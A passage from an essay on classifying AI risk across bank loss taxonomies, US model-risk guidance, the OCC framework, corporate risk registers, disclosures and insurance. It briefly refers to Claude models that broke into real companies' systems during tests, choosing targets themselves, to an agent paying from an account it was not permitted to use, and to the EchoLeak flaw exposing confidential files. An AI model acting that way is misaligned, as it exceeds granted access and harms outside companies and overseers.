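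The best argument for treating AI as a separate risk is that somebody has to be responsible for it before losses occur. Suppose a bank's refunds, sales and payments departments all use assistants built on the same language model. After the model is updated, the assistants approve bad refunds, recommend unsuitable products and pay some invoices twice. Each department sees a small rise in its usual losses and may not tell the others. A manager responsible for AI would know that all three depend on one model, and could test the update first or have a replacement ready. That manager will get a budget more easily if the bank lists AI as a separate risk.

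The argument for treating AI as a driver of losses, rather than as its own loss category, is that it changes how losses happen more than what they are. Suppose a bank loses €10 million to external fraud in each of two years, and in the second year €4 million of this goes to criminals who use AI to imitate customers' voices. If the bank moves that €4 million to an AI category, reported fraud falls to €6 million, although customers are no safer and the fraud department still has to stop the payments. The AI category would also take in more unrelated losses as banks use AI in more of their work.

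The second argument is stronger for loss records. If the bank in this example recorded AI involvement as an attribute of each loss, it would still report €10 million of fraud and could see that €4 million of it involved AI. It could also give AI its own line and manager in its plans, since those do not total past losses.

When ORX collected taxonomies from 60 firms, it found that they increasingly used "themes", which cut across the usual categories, and that their practice varied widely. ORX's *EBA finalises new operational risk event taxonomy* (2025) reports that ORX is adding a cyber theme to its loss data, which it considers a good match for the EBA's attribute. In 2023 ORX also added guidance on AI and machine learning to its event taxonomy. It never intended firms to adopt the whole taxonomy, but it has published a mapping to the EBA's, and firms that do use the whole taxonomy can work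 out most of the EBA's categories from their own.

Experts quoted in Risk.net's *New EBA taxonomy could help integrate emerging op risks* think attributes will let banks track AI. Since the EBA's list has no attribute for AI, each bank would have to create its own, and supervisors could compare the results only if banks defined the attribute the same way.

A common definition of an AI-related loss would be difficult to agree on. Banks could tag every loss in which an AI system played a part, or only those that would not have happened without one. The EBA faced a similar choice with climate change, because nobody can say whether a particular flood would have happened without it. It told banks to tag all losses from extreme weather and monitor whether they became more frequent or severe. Banks could similarly tag all losses involving AI, but the tags would not show how much damage AI had caused.

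More attributes also mean more work. The EBA originally proposed five for environmental and social matters, including one for greenwashing, but reduced them to two after respondents complained that staff would have to examine losses one by one. It kept the greenwashing attribute even though most respondents regarded greenwashing as a factor that could affect existing risks, which is also how many risk managers see AI.

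The EBA is consulting until 31 December 2026 on rules for how banks should manage operational risk, including their data and taxonomies, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA consults on RTS on operational risk management framework* (2026). Banks could use the consultation to ask for an AI attribute, but the Commission would have to amend its regulation to add one to the common list.

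## US bank guidance on model risk

European banks apply the EBA's categories after a faulty model has cost them money. US supervisors have focused on preventing such losses through guidance on model risk. If a bank's model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default and 4% do, the bank has charged too little interest and loses money, even though its computers worked and its staff followed every procedure.

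The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published joint guidance on model risk in April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, traces it to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together in a crash. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which excludes generative AI and AI agents.

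### How SR 11-7 came to cover machine learning

In 2011 the agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A neural network that estimates a borrower's chance of default fits this definition, so banks could treat early machine learning as one more kind of model. The Bank Policy Institute (2021), which represents large banks, told NIST that banks were extending their existing model governance to AI. In 2025 GAO, the US Congress's auditor, argued that the regulator of credit unions could address AI risks better if its model guidance were more detailed and covered more models.

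The guidance fit less well as models became more complex. A validator, the person who checks a model, can see from a short formula whether a higher income lowers the estimated chance of default. No single number in a large neural network shows this. The validator can still change an applicant's income and see how the estimate changes, or compare the network with a simpler model. The bank can also compare the estimates with who later repays. But when a language model writes a letter to a customer, it produces no estimate to check in these ways.

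Banks complained about this before the agencies acted. The Bank Policy Institute told the White House that the 2011 guidance was ill-suited to modern AI and was delaying fraud detection and cybersecurity tools, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*. The American Bankers Association asked the agencies to update the guidance for generative AI and clarify who was responsible for models that banks buy. It also wanted a taxonomy of AI tools to settle which ones the guidance covered, according to FindKnowDo's *Bankers Urge Principles-Based Approach to AI Regulation; Preemption of State Law*.

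### What SR 26-2 covers

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps most of the old definition of a model but limits it to "complex" methods and drops the word "mathematical". The definition excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without any statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the 2011 version was mainly for those with at least $1 billion. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, notes that the agencies put less emphasis on keeping validators separate from developers. They now care more about the rigour of a review than about reporting lines. They say they will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe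 practices that result from poorly managed model risk.

The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models, and assess it from three things:

- Inherent risk comes from the model itself. It rises with the model's complexity, the number of assumptions and how much depends on them, and problems with the data.
- Exposure is how much the output matters to the bank's decisions. A bank can measure it, for example by the size of the loan portfolio that the model affects.
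- Purpose is what the model is for. The agencies generally consider a model riskier if the bank uses it to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risks.

Exposure and purpose together determine how material a model is. A neural network that predicts when branches will run out of printer paper has fairly high inherent risk but hardly any materiality, so the bank could simply list and monitor it. A short formula that sets the interest rate on $5 billion of mortgages has less inherent risk but deserves far more scrutiny. The agencies give no scale for combining inherent risk and materiality, so two assessors could rank models between these extremes differently. A sound and accurate model can also carry high risk if a bank uses it for the wrong task.

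The agencies also advise banks to assess aggregate risk, which comes from connections between models. Suppose a bank has one model for mortgages and another for loans to builders, and both assume that house prices will never fall by more than 10%. Each may pass its own review, but both will fail if prices fall by 25%.

In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they consider these technologies "novel and rapidly evolving." The guidance still covers other AI. For excluded tools, a bank should choose controls using its general risk management and governance practices.

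The footnote does not define generative or agentic AI. If a bank uses a language model only to estimate the probability that a complaint concerns fraud, one assessor could exclude the model because the technology is generative, while another could include it because it produces a number, as an older classifier would.

### Validating a language model

The agencies list three components of validation: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. Suppose a bank wants to apply them to a language model it rents from an AI company. The bank uses the model to answer customers' questions about fees, summarise contracts and draft letters.

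To check conceptual soundness, a validator examines the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. For a credit model, this could mean asking why the developers left out loans from a recession. The bank can do little of this for the language model, because the AI company may not disclose its training data or design. Banks have long had this problem with purchased models. The agencies acknowledge that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but still advise banks to understand a vendor model's design and development data.

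Even full disclosure would help less with a language model than with a credit model. A validator who read all the training data still could not predict what the chatbot would say about overdraft fees. The agencies accept that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical than examining the theory behind a model. The bank could therefore compare several language models on its own questions. It could also review the parts it built, such as the instructions, the fee documents the chatbot can search and the filters on its answers. This would usefully check the application but leave the model itself largely unexamined.

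Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what happened. If a credit model predicts 200 defaults among 10,000 loans and 320 borrowers default, the bank knows how far off the model was. Reviewers can check answers to the fee questions in a similar way, because the bank's price list contains the correct answer to each. If they check 1,000 randomly chosen answers and find no errors, the bank can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%, since at that rate the chance of 1,000 correct answers in a row is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. But with 200,000 answers a month, an error rate of 0.3% would still mean 600 wrong answers a month. The calculation also assumes that future questions will resemble the sample.

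The contract summaries are harder to check than credit estimates, because no later event, such as a default, will show whether they were right. Two lawyers may disagree about whether a summary left out something important, so the bank has to write a marking scheme and measure how often its reviewers agree. A language model can also give different answers to the same question, so one good answer does not show that the next will be good.

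Ongoing monitoring is the part of the guidance that applies best to AI. For example, a bank can keep 500 test questions and run them again after every update. If the number of correct answers falls from 490 to 465, it can investigate or return to the old version, if the vendor still offers it. Banks generally validate a model before its first use, but when a vendor updates its model every few weeks, the bank is soon using a different model from the one it validated. Monitoring therefore has to catch some of the problems that validation before first use would catch in older types of models.

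The agencies also recommend that developers start with a clear statement of purpose, and that banks consider further analysis before they extend a model to a new use. A general-purpose language model has no single purpose, so a bank can validate each use separately and list "answers fee questions" and "summarises contracts" as two entries in its inventory. Good results on fee questions would then not count as evidence that the model summarises contracts well.

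Entering each use separately makes aggregate risk more important. Suppose each of the bank's three uses fails on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail on the same day once in a million days. If the failures come from faults in the shared model, all three could fail together on one day in 100. The agencies' advice on common dependencies applies to this case unchanged.

A bank that uses AI agents has to check their actions as well as their answers. An agent might correctly report that it paid an invoice, but have used an account it was not supposed to use. A validator would need the agent's logs and a safe copy of the bank's systems to test it in.

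### Was the exclusion justified?

The difficulty with conceptual soundness is a reason for the exclusion. If an examiner had insisted on a full account of a rented language model's design, the bank would probably have produced a lot of documentation and learned little. The American Banker piece accepts that applying the 2011 guidance rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed careful deployment. Another American Banker opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, suggests that the agencies left generative AI out because it changes too fast for any fixed framework.

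Speed is a weaker reason, because SR 26-2 is fairly flexible. The agencies set no timetable for validation, let methods vary between models and promise not to criticise banks that do things differently. This seems unlikely to have held back a bank with a chatbot. Still, banks had reason to doubt that the guidance would stay flexible. According to Orrick, industry feedback and OCC comments indicated that the 2011 guidance had been applied more prescriptively than intended. GAO had also concluded that the 2011 guidance was legally a rule.

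Critics object mainly to the lack of a replacement. RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026) complains that the agencies removed AI from the rulebook just as banks were building it into lending and trading, and gave no timeline for a replacement. According to American Banker, examiners will probably keep asking how a bank tests and challenges its AI, without a common standard for the answer. One bank could check 1,000 of its chatbot's answers and another 20, and both could say they had followed their own practices.

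The exclusion also creates an odd incentive, because a bank that replaces a statistical credit model with a language model moves the decision outside the guidance even though the same loans are at stake. Lending laws still apply, and the agencies can still act against unsafe practices. A boundary based on what the bank uses the system for would have avoided the problem.

The same piece also raises an objection about agents that work together. Under the 2011 guidance, each model had a named owner and a validator. Suppose one agent misreads a salary of $50,000 as $500,000, a second calculates how much the applicant can borrow, and a third approves the loan. The second and third agents did their tasks correctly, so reviewing them separately would reveal no fault. This is a good argument for testing the whole chain, as the agencies' idea of aggregate risk already suggests for ordinary models.

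### Treasury's framework and the OCC's

Banks already had a common list of AI controls at the time of the exclusion. On 19 February 2026 the US Treasury released an AI lexicon and the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (ZwillGen, *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services*, 2026). The lexicon gives legal, technical and business staff shared definitions. American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* reports that inconsistent terms had made it harder for banks to defend against cyber threats, bias and compliance problems.

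The framework adapts NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023 for all industries. A bank first fills in a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI. It can then choose from 230 control objectives sorted by stage of adoption, according to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*. Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* notes that the Treasury partnership behind the framework calls it "industry-led" and says that more than 100 financial institutions took part.

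The framework is voluntary, but ZwillGen expects it to become a reference for examinations, audits and contracts. Two banks using it would work from the same list, though they could still disagree about how much testing an objective requires. It classifies controls, so it would not help a bank count its AI failures by type. KPMG lists SR 11-7 among the framework's references, but the agencies withdrew that guidance two months after the framework's release.

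In April the agencies also promised to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said they would do so "in the near future". The request was still only planned in June, according to The Financial Express's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and OCC's *2026 News Releases* (2026) lists no such request up to 6 August.

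By June, examiners were already asking about AI in routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for its examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Many of those banks are far below the $30 billion threshold. Later that month, attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies, which had excluded agents, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

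On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners on banks' use of AI, or "super intelligence" in the new federal terminology. It applies mainly to generative and agentic AI. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category, because AI can add to or change risks that banks already manage, such as operational and credit risk. This position is close to the view that AI is a driver of losses.

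The OCC suggests classifying an AI system by the potential consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people supervise it, with less weight on technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. SR 26-2 does not treat the rule-based agent as a model.

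The OCC also keeps part of the older approach. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), some principles of model risk management may still be useful, but banks may adapt them for systems with variable output, outside vendors or continuous updates. Monitoring may cover rare, harmful events as well as average performance. This is fairly consistent with the results of trying the validation steps on a language model. The framework gives examiners a common set of questions, but it sets no expectations for banks and comes from only one of the three agencies, so it doesn't give banks a common standard.

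The guidelines that the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed in November 2025 cover generative AI and AI agents as well as older kinds of AI, and apply to financial institutions generally. Institutions would list their uses of AI and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. These ratings resemble exposure and inherent risk in SR 26-2, which suggests that the US agencies could have extended their method of ranking risks to generative AI, even if they left out some of the validation steps.

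### Where the events land

If a bank's chatbot gave a customer the same wrong answer that Air Canada's did, whether SR 26-2 applied would depend on how the chatbot produced it. A chatbot that followed fixed rules would not be a model, and the footnote would exclude one that used generative AI. The guidance could cover a chatbot that used older machine learning, for example to calculate which of 50 prepared answers best matched the question, but assessors might disagree about whether the method was complex enough.

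The OCC's framework avoids this difficulty because examiners can start with the consequences of an error. The bank can correct a mistaken refund decision by paying the customer, so an examiner might put the chatbot in a low tier. But if the chatbot serves 200,000 customers a month, another examiner could reasonably choose a higher tier.

An award of this size would matter little under SR 26-2's definition of model risk, which counts only financial consequences. The agencies' 2011 list also included damage to a bank's reputation, which could cost more than the refund, but SR 26-2 omits it. Ten days before publishing SR 26-2, the agencies issued a rule that prohibits regulators from using reputation risk.

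SR 26-2 does not cover the Claude models that broke into the companies' systems, because they were both generative and agentic. The definition of model risk would also fit them badly, because it mentions decisions that people make using a model's output, whereas these models carried out the break-ins themselves.

The OCC's framework would suit such an agent better, at least if a bank had been running the tests. Before deployment, the bank may document which systems an agent can access, what it can do and when a person has to step in. The models had powerful tools and a lot of autonomy, and nobody could fully undo the effects of a malicious package once outside systems had run it, which all points to a high tier. But the testers thought the models had no internet access. An assessor who believed the same would have expected a failure to harm only a fictional company, and could have put the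 agent in a low tier.

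## Company risk registers, annual reports and insurance

Outside banking, few companies have a supervisor who asks how they classify AI risks. Many large ones use enterprise risk management, in which senior managers review all of the firm's main risks together. They keep a register that sorts these risks under headings such as strategic, financial, operational, compliance and reputational. Each entry has a rating and an owner responsible for managing the risk. The rating is often likelihood multiplied by impact, each scored from 1 to 5. A furniture maker might score a factory fire 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, giving a rating of 5 out of 25. If it sends only entries rated above 10 to its board, the fire risk would not be included.

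A risk register can include events that have not happened yet, which a bank's loss records omit. A company that used Microsoft's Copilot could have listed "the assistant reveals confidential files" before anyone found the EchoLeak flaw, and kept the entry after Microsoft fixed it.

### Risk as an effect on objectives

ISO 31000, an international risk management standard last revised in 2018, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the objectives of the organisation using the standard. The organisation therefore records harm to other people in its risk register only when that harm threatens one of its own objectives.

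Suppose a landlord with 100 flats uses AI to screen 500 applicants. The software rejects 80 people who would have been good tenants, but every flat still fills. If the landlord's only objective is to collect rent, these rejections don't count as a risk. If a rejected applicant might sue, the landlord could add "discrimination claim" to the risk register and rate it by the likely cost. That rating would fall if the landlord thought the applicants would never find out why they were rejected.

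ISO 31000 lets each organisation choose its own objectives, so its definition of risk allows a firm to ignore harm to outsiders but does not require it to. The landlord could make fair treatment of applicants an objective, and then the 80 rejections would count even if nobody sued.

### What the AI guidance adds

ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), adapts ISO 31000 to AI. It keeps that standard's clause structure and adds advice where AI needs it, according to the AI Standards Hub. Organisations identify AI risks by looking at their AI-related objectives and at sources of risk, as ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* explains. The OECD notes that two annexes list common examples of each.

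The standard's objectives include fairness, safety, privacy and environmental impact. Its sources of risk include a high level of automation and a lack of transparency. When a risk is described by its cause, event and impact, a source is a kind of cause, and an objective indicates where the impact would fall. The standard does not specify the events or the headings in the register, so the firm chooses its own.

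A landlord who adopted fairness from this list of objectives would have to consider wrongly rejected applicants, which could change the landlord's risk register. The standard also advises organisations to assess the consequences for individuals and society separately from those for the business. But none of the listed objectives concerns employment, so a firm that followed the list closely could still leave the graduates it no longer hires out of its register.

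COSO, a group of US accounting and auditing associations, publishes separate frameworks for enterprise risk management and for internal control, the checks that keep a firm's operations, reporting and compliance in order. Its 2021 guidance applied the risk management framework to AI, according to *Considering Recent COSO Guidance* from the accountants' society TSCPA. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) applies the internal control framework, keeping its five components and 17 principles "instead of creating a separate governance framework".

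COSO adds one classification, which sorts common uses of generative AI into eight types of capability according to what a system does for the firm, such as performing a step in turning data into a decision. An auditor can use these types to choose which controls to test, but they don't classify what went wrong. Neither COSO nor the ISO/IEC standard adds AI as a heading beside operational or compliance risk.

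Whoever fills in the register also needs to understand both AI and risk management, and there may be few people who do. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI experts were asked about safety practices. Enterprise risk management drew the most "I don't know" answers, at 26%. The researchers who ran the survey thought many respondents did not know what it was.

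The term "risk management" is also vague in writing on AI. Saeri and colleagues collected 831 measures for reducing AI risk from 13 well-known documents, and 125 of these were forms of risk management. All 13 documents referred to risk management, but some defined it as only finding, assessing and reducing risks, while others added governance or monitoring after a system's release.

### One wrong answer, three owners

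The wrong answer that Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt shows how one AI failure can fall under several risk categories. A customer-service manager would class it as an operational failure. The airline's lawyers would class it as a compliance problem because the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, and the communications department would class it as reputational damage because news outlets around the world covered the case.

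Here is how an invented airline might rate the risk that its chatbot misleads customers, with an estimate of the average annual cost:

| Heading | Possible consequence | Owner | Likelihood × impact | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Staff spend time correcting mistakes | Head of customer service | 5 × 1 = 5 | $30,000 |
| Compliance | Customers bring claims | General counsel | 3 × 2 = 6 | $40,000 |
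| Reputational | A mistake makes the news and bookings fall | Head of communications | 2 × 4 = 8 | $50,000 |

If the board sees only entries above 10, it will see none of these. The headings also affect whether the airline fixes the chatbot. Suppose checking every answer against the official policy would cost $60,000 a year and prevent all the losses. The head of customer service, who would have to pay for it, would save only $30,000, while the airline as a whole would save $120,000.

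Merging the entries carelessly could cause the opposite mistake. A manager who combines the highest likelihood with the highest impact gets a rating of 5 × 4 = 20, but the 5 and the 4 describe different outcomes, because the mistakes that happen every week rarely make the news. The airline would do better to register one event, "the chatbot misleads a customer", with one owner, and list the three consequences under it, each with its own estimates. This is close to Politano's rule of one primary event with every material impact listed.

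### What companies tell investors

Registers are usually private, but listed companies publish some of their contents. In the United States, public companies describe their most significant risks in an annual filing, Form 10-K. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) found that 72% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, disclosed AI as a material risk in filings available by mid-August 2025. Vien's *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI* (2025) gives the earlier figures as 12% in 2023 and 58% in 2024. An April 2026 press release, *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (PR Newswire, 2026), put the 2025 share at 83%. The two counts may assign filings to years differently.

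The Autonomy Institute found that 380 of 503 S&P 500 filings (76%) added or expanded language on AI risk in 2025, according to Stanford Law School's *Material by Design*.

Smaller companies disclose AI risks less often. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 US companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in their business description.

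The studies differ on which AI risks companies mention most. The Conference Board found that reputational risk was the most common, mentioned by 38% of companies, followed by cybersecurity at 20%. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read the AI passages of 50 companies and found an average of 11 sentences on legal risks, 8 on competition and 2 on reputation. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026), a study of UK annual reports, found that strategic and competitive risks were the most common, appearing in 27.4% of reports for 2025, and that reputational and ethical risks ranked fifth.

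Some of this difference comes from the choice of companies and from counting sentences in one study and companies or reports in the others, but some comes from how the studies categorize risks. The Conference Board counts errors by consumer-facing AI as a reputational risk, which 42 companies disclosed. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put their label for AI failures and limitations under "societal" risks. In the UK study, a chatbot's errors could count as "Operational/Technical". A firm's disclosure about a faulty chatbot could therefore add to a different total in each study.

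### How consistently can people sort the disclosures?

In the study by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, two of the researchers labelled the sentences independently, using a shared guide, and a sentence could have several labels. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For reputational risk, the two agreed on 95.5% of sentences, but kappa was only 0.75. Few sentences concerned reputation, so two people who mostly answered "no" would often agree by chance. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 82%, which gives a kappa of (0.955 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.75. Legal risk had lower raw agreement, at 90%, but a higher kappa of 0.80, because chance agreement was only about 50%. Kappa was 0.82 for societal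 risk and 0.60 for competitive risk.

These results are fairly good, but the two coders had helped develop the categories, and the sentences they sorted often named the type of risk. A manager classifying a new failure gets less help from the wording.

Jaworski and Sutton used an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, to classify passages from 9,821 reports by 1,362 UK companies. They compared its labels with a person's on 474 passages using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of labels both chose by the number that either chose. If the person chose "cybersecurity" and the model chose "cybersecurity", "operational" and "reputational", the score would be 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33. The average score across the study's ten risk categories was also 0.33.

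The low score suggests that the ten categories overlap a great deal. It does not mean that the model was wrong two-thirds of the time, because the model tended to add labels and many of them were valid. The researchers had only one human annotator, so it is not known how well two people would have agreed. That person's labels were also revised after a comparison with the model's.

### Many warnings, few details

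In the UK study, the share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. Jaworski and Sutton also rated how informative the passages were. A statement that AI "may impact our business" is boilerplate. A statement that AI regulation may affect compliance identifies an area of risk but gives no details. A substantive passage describes how the harm could happen and what the company is doing about it, such as how much it has spent to bring three systems into line with a new law. Only 67 of the 643 reports that mentioned AI risk in 2025 were mostly substantive, or 4.3% of all reports.

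Companies may have good reasons to be vague. A detailed account of a weakness could help someone who later sues, and some boards may not yet have any details to give. Annual reports also contain very little about actual failures. Gemini flagged past harm from AI in seven reports over the whole period, but the researchers found that only four described a real incident. An investor can use these reports to see which risks companies consider worth mentioning, but not to estimate how often AI fails.

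JPMorganChase's annual filing from February 2026 is more detailed than most. It was the bank's first to list AI as a separate risk factor, as Jones (2026) reported in *AI won't stay in its risk category*. The bank put this entry under "Strategic", but the entry covers inaccurate output, attacks on AI agents, criminals' use of AI, conflicting laws, faster competitors and AI agents that come between the bank and its customers. Several of these are operational or compliance risks. AI also appears under two other strategic risks, management's planning and competition, so the separate entry does not contain all the AI risks in the filing.

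In line with ISO 31000's definition of risk, the bank's entry treats the effect of AI on jobs as a problem for the bank. It warns that over-reliance on AI could leave the bank short of qualified staff "due to reduced hiring or retention of employees", but doesn't mention the people it would not hire. The list covers harm to clients and customers, but it doesn't include an agent breaking into the systems of a company that is neither, as the Claude models did.

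Other companies' filings have similar gaps. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no disclosure about AI displacing workers in their sample of 50. In the UK study, 8.5% of reports in 2025 mentioned effects on the workforce, up from 0.3% in 2020, but a report could be counted even if it only raised concerns about the company's own shortage of skills.

### Keeping track of classifications

In *Risk Taxonomy as Governance Infrastructure*, a University of Glasgow paper, Finch and Shah (2026) argue that a taxonomy's value depends on traceability. They mean that a firm can explain how it defined a category, who put a risk there and on what evidence, and what has changed since.

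Finch and Shah reviewed the annual reports of Barclays, Lloyds and NatWest for 2022 to 2024 and found that the main risk categories hardly changed, although the banks did change the emphasis and level of detail. The 12 broad types of risk in the paper's comparison include model risk and technology but not AI. They conclude that firms would gain more from managing their existing categories better than from inventing new ones.

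Reclassifying entries in a company's risk register can create a false trend. Suppose a new manager moves 12 chatbot failures from "reputational" to "operational", so the number of operational entries rises from 40 one year to 52 the next. That is a 30% increase, though nothing has got worse. Without a record of the move, the board could spend money on a problem that hasn't grown.

Finch and Shah recommend that firms keep a register of definitions with named owners, dated versions of the taxonomy, and a "cross-walk" that shows where each old category went. These records are especially important when several lists have to match. A bank may use separate categories for its risk register, incidents and models, each with a different owner. If only one set changes, its totals may no longer match the others.

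The argument fits AI well because explanations of AI failures can change, as Anthropic's did after the Claude intrusions. A company that overwrote its first classification would lose the record of the change and the reason for it.

But the paper's evidence does not fully support its main claim. Banks' annual reports don't show how they classify risks internally. The researchers used their own judgement to rate how hard each type of risk is to trace, and they did not test whether banks with better records make better decisions or lose less money. A firm can also keep perfect records of a bad classification. For example, if its register has no place for harm to outsiders, a complete history of the entries will not reveal that harm. Traceability makes a taxonomy easier to correct, but that is a smaller benefit than the paper claims.

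### Which insurance policy pays?

A poorly chosen heading in a risk register may delay a repair. In insurance, the category of a loss can decide who pays for it, because companies usually buy several policies that each cover particular kinds of loss. Most of these policies were not written with AI in mind, and insurers call the AI cover they may provide unintentionally "silent AI".

Suppose a contractor uses an AI agent to run the heating in a client's office building. One January weekend the agent misreads the calendar and turns the heating off. The pipes freeze and burst, causing $300,000 of damage. The contractor has three policies, with terms that are common but vary between insurers:

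| Policy | What it mainly covers | Why the insurer might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Data breaches, ransomware and other security failures | Nobody attacked the system, and the policy excludes physical damage |
| Professional liability | Clients' financial losses from negligent advice or services | The policy excludes property damage |
| General liability | Injuries to other people and damage to their property | The policy excludes mistakes in professional services |

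Each refusal is reasonable on its own, but together they leave the contractor to pay the whole bill. The gap existed before AI, and a human engineer who misread the calendar could leave the contractor in the same position. AI makes the gap more important because companies are giving software more of the work that professionals used to do, including work with physical consequences.

The wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot cost Moffatt money but caused no injury or property damage, so general liability insurance would normally not apply. Cyber insurance would probably not apply either, because there was no breach. Professional liability insurance is the closest match, if the airline's policy treated information about fares as a professional service. In any case, C$812 would be far below the amount a large company usually pays before its insurance starts. A policy would matter only if the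 chatbot misled thousands of customers, and the insurer might then dispute whether that was one claim or thousands.

### Exclusions for generative AI

Some insurers have started to remove silent AI cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts policy wordings for US insurers, made available three standard generative AI exclusions that insurers can choose to add to general liability policies. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third is for policies that cover a company's products and completed work.

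The exclusions define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, such as text, images or code, so coverage depends on the technology as well as the damage. The broadest exclusion would apply if the heating agent used a language model, but probably not if it used an older machine-learning program that only predicted temperatures, even if the same pipes burst. SR 26-2, the US bank guidance on model risk, has the same weakness.

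Insurers and customers may also disagree about how much of the loss AI has to cause. Suppose an employee asks a chatbot to draft a safety manual, then edits it and leaves out a warning. If a worker is later injured, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, and the employer could blame the edit. To settle this, an investigator would need the original draft, which the employer may not have kept.

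Verisk's exclusions would make little difference to a case like Moffatt's, which general liability insurance didn't normally cover anyway. A broader exclusion from the US insurer W. R. Berkley could make a difference. Berkley drafted it for professional liability policies and policies that protect directors, and it excludes claims based on almost any actual or alleged use of AI. With that wording, the airline and its insurer would have to establish whether the chatbot used AI at all, which the tribunal never established.

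Insurers have an understandable reason for excluding AI. A driver's mistake leads to one accident, but an error in a popular model could affect 10,000 companies on the same day and leave an insurer with 10,000 claims. However, a broad exclusion also removes cover for ordinary accidents in which AI played only a small part, and AI's involvement will be harder to avoid as more software includes it.

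### Policies written for AI

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. For example, a company that sells fraud-detection software might promise customers that the software will catch 95% of fraudulent payments, and insure the compensation it would owe if the software missed that target.

In 2025 the startup Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, launched a policy that covers legal claims arising when an AI tool underperforms. One example of underperformance given at the launch was a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%.

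This is useful protection if a system gets worse, but it may not cover the errors that everyone expected. Under such a policy, a customer misled by one of the first 500 wrong answers could have a valid claim against the company, even though the company could not claim from its insurer. Whether Moffatt's case would qualify would depend on how accurate the airline's chatbot was supposed to be, so the company and the insurer have to agree in advance on how to measure accuracy. They need the same kind of test and limit that vulnerability catalogues need for statistical flaws.

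The data leak and the Claude intrusions fit existing cyber insurance better. If an attacker had used EchoLeak to steal customer records, a typical policy would cover the cost of investigating the breach and notifying customers, unless the policy had an AI exclusion. The companies that the Claude models broke into could make similar claims, because cyber policies generally cover unauthorised access even if the insurer hasn't identified a criminal.

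Cover for the company running the tests is less certain. Liability policies usually exclude deliberate harm, and the testers deliberately told the models to attack something. But they did not intend to attack a real company, so they would have a good argument that the harm was accidental. An insurer might answer that the models chose the targets themselves. It would then be unclear whether the policy should treat a model's choice like an employee's, since most policies were written when only people could make such choices.

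None of these policies would cover the diffuse effect of AI on jobs. A company can insure against claims of unfair dismissal, but a graduate it never hired usually has no claim.

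## The MIT AI Risk Repository

The AI Risk Repository, run by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, covers AI risks to anyone, whereas company registers and insurance policies sort them by what they could cost a company. It has a database of risks taken from existing classifications and two taxonomies for sorting them, one by cause and one by domain, or kind of harm.

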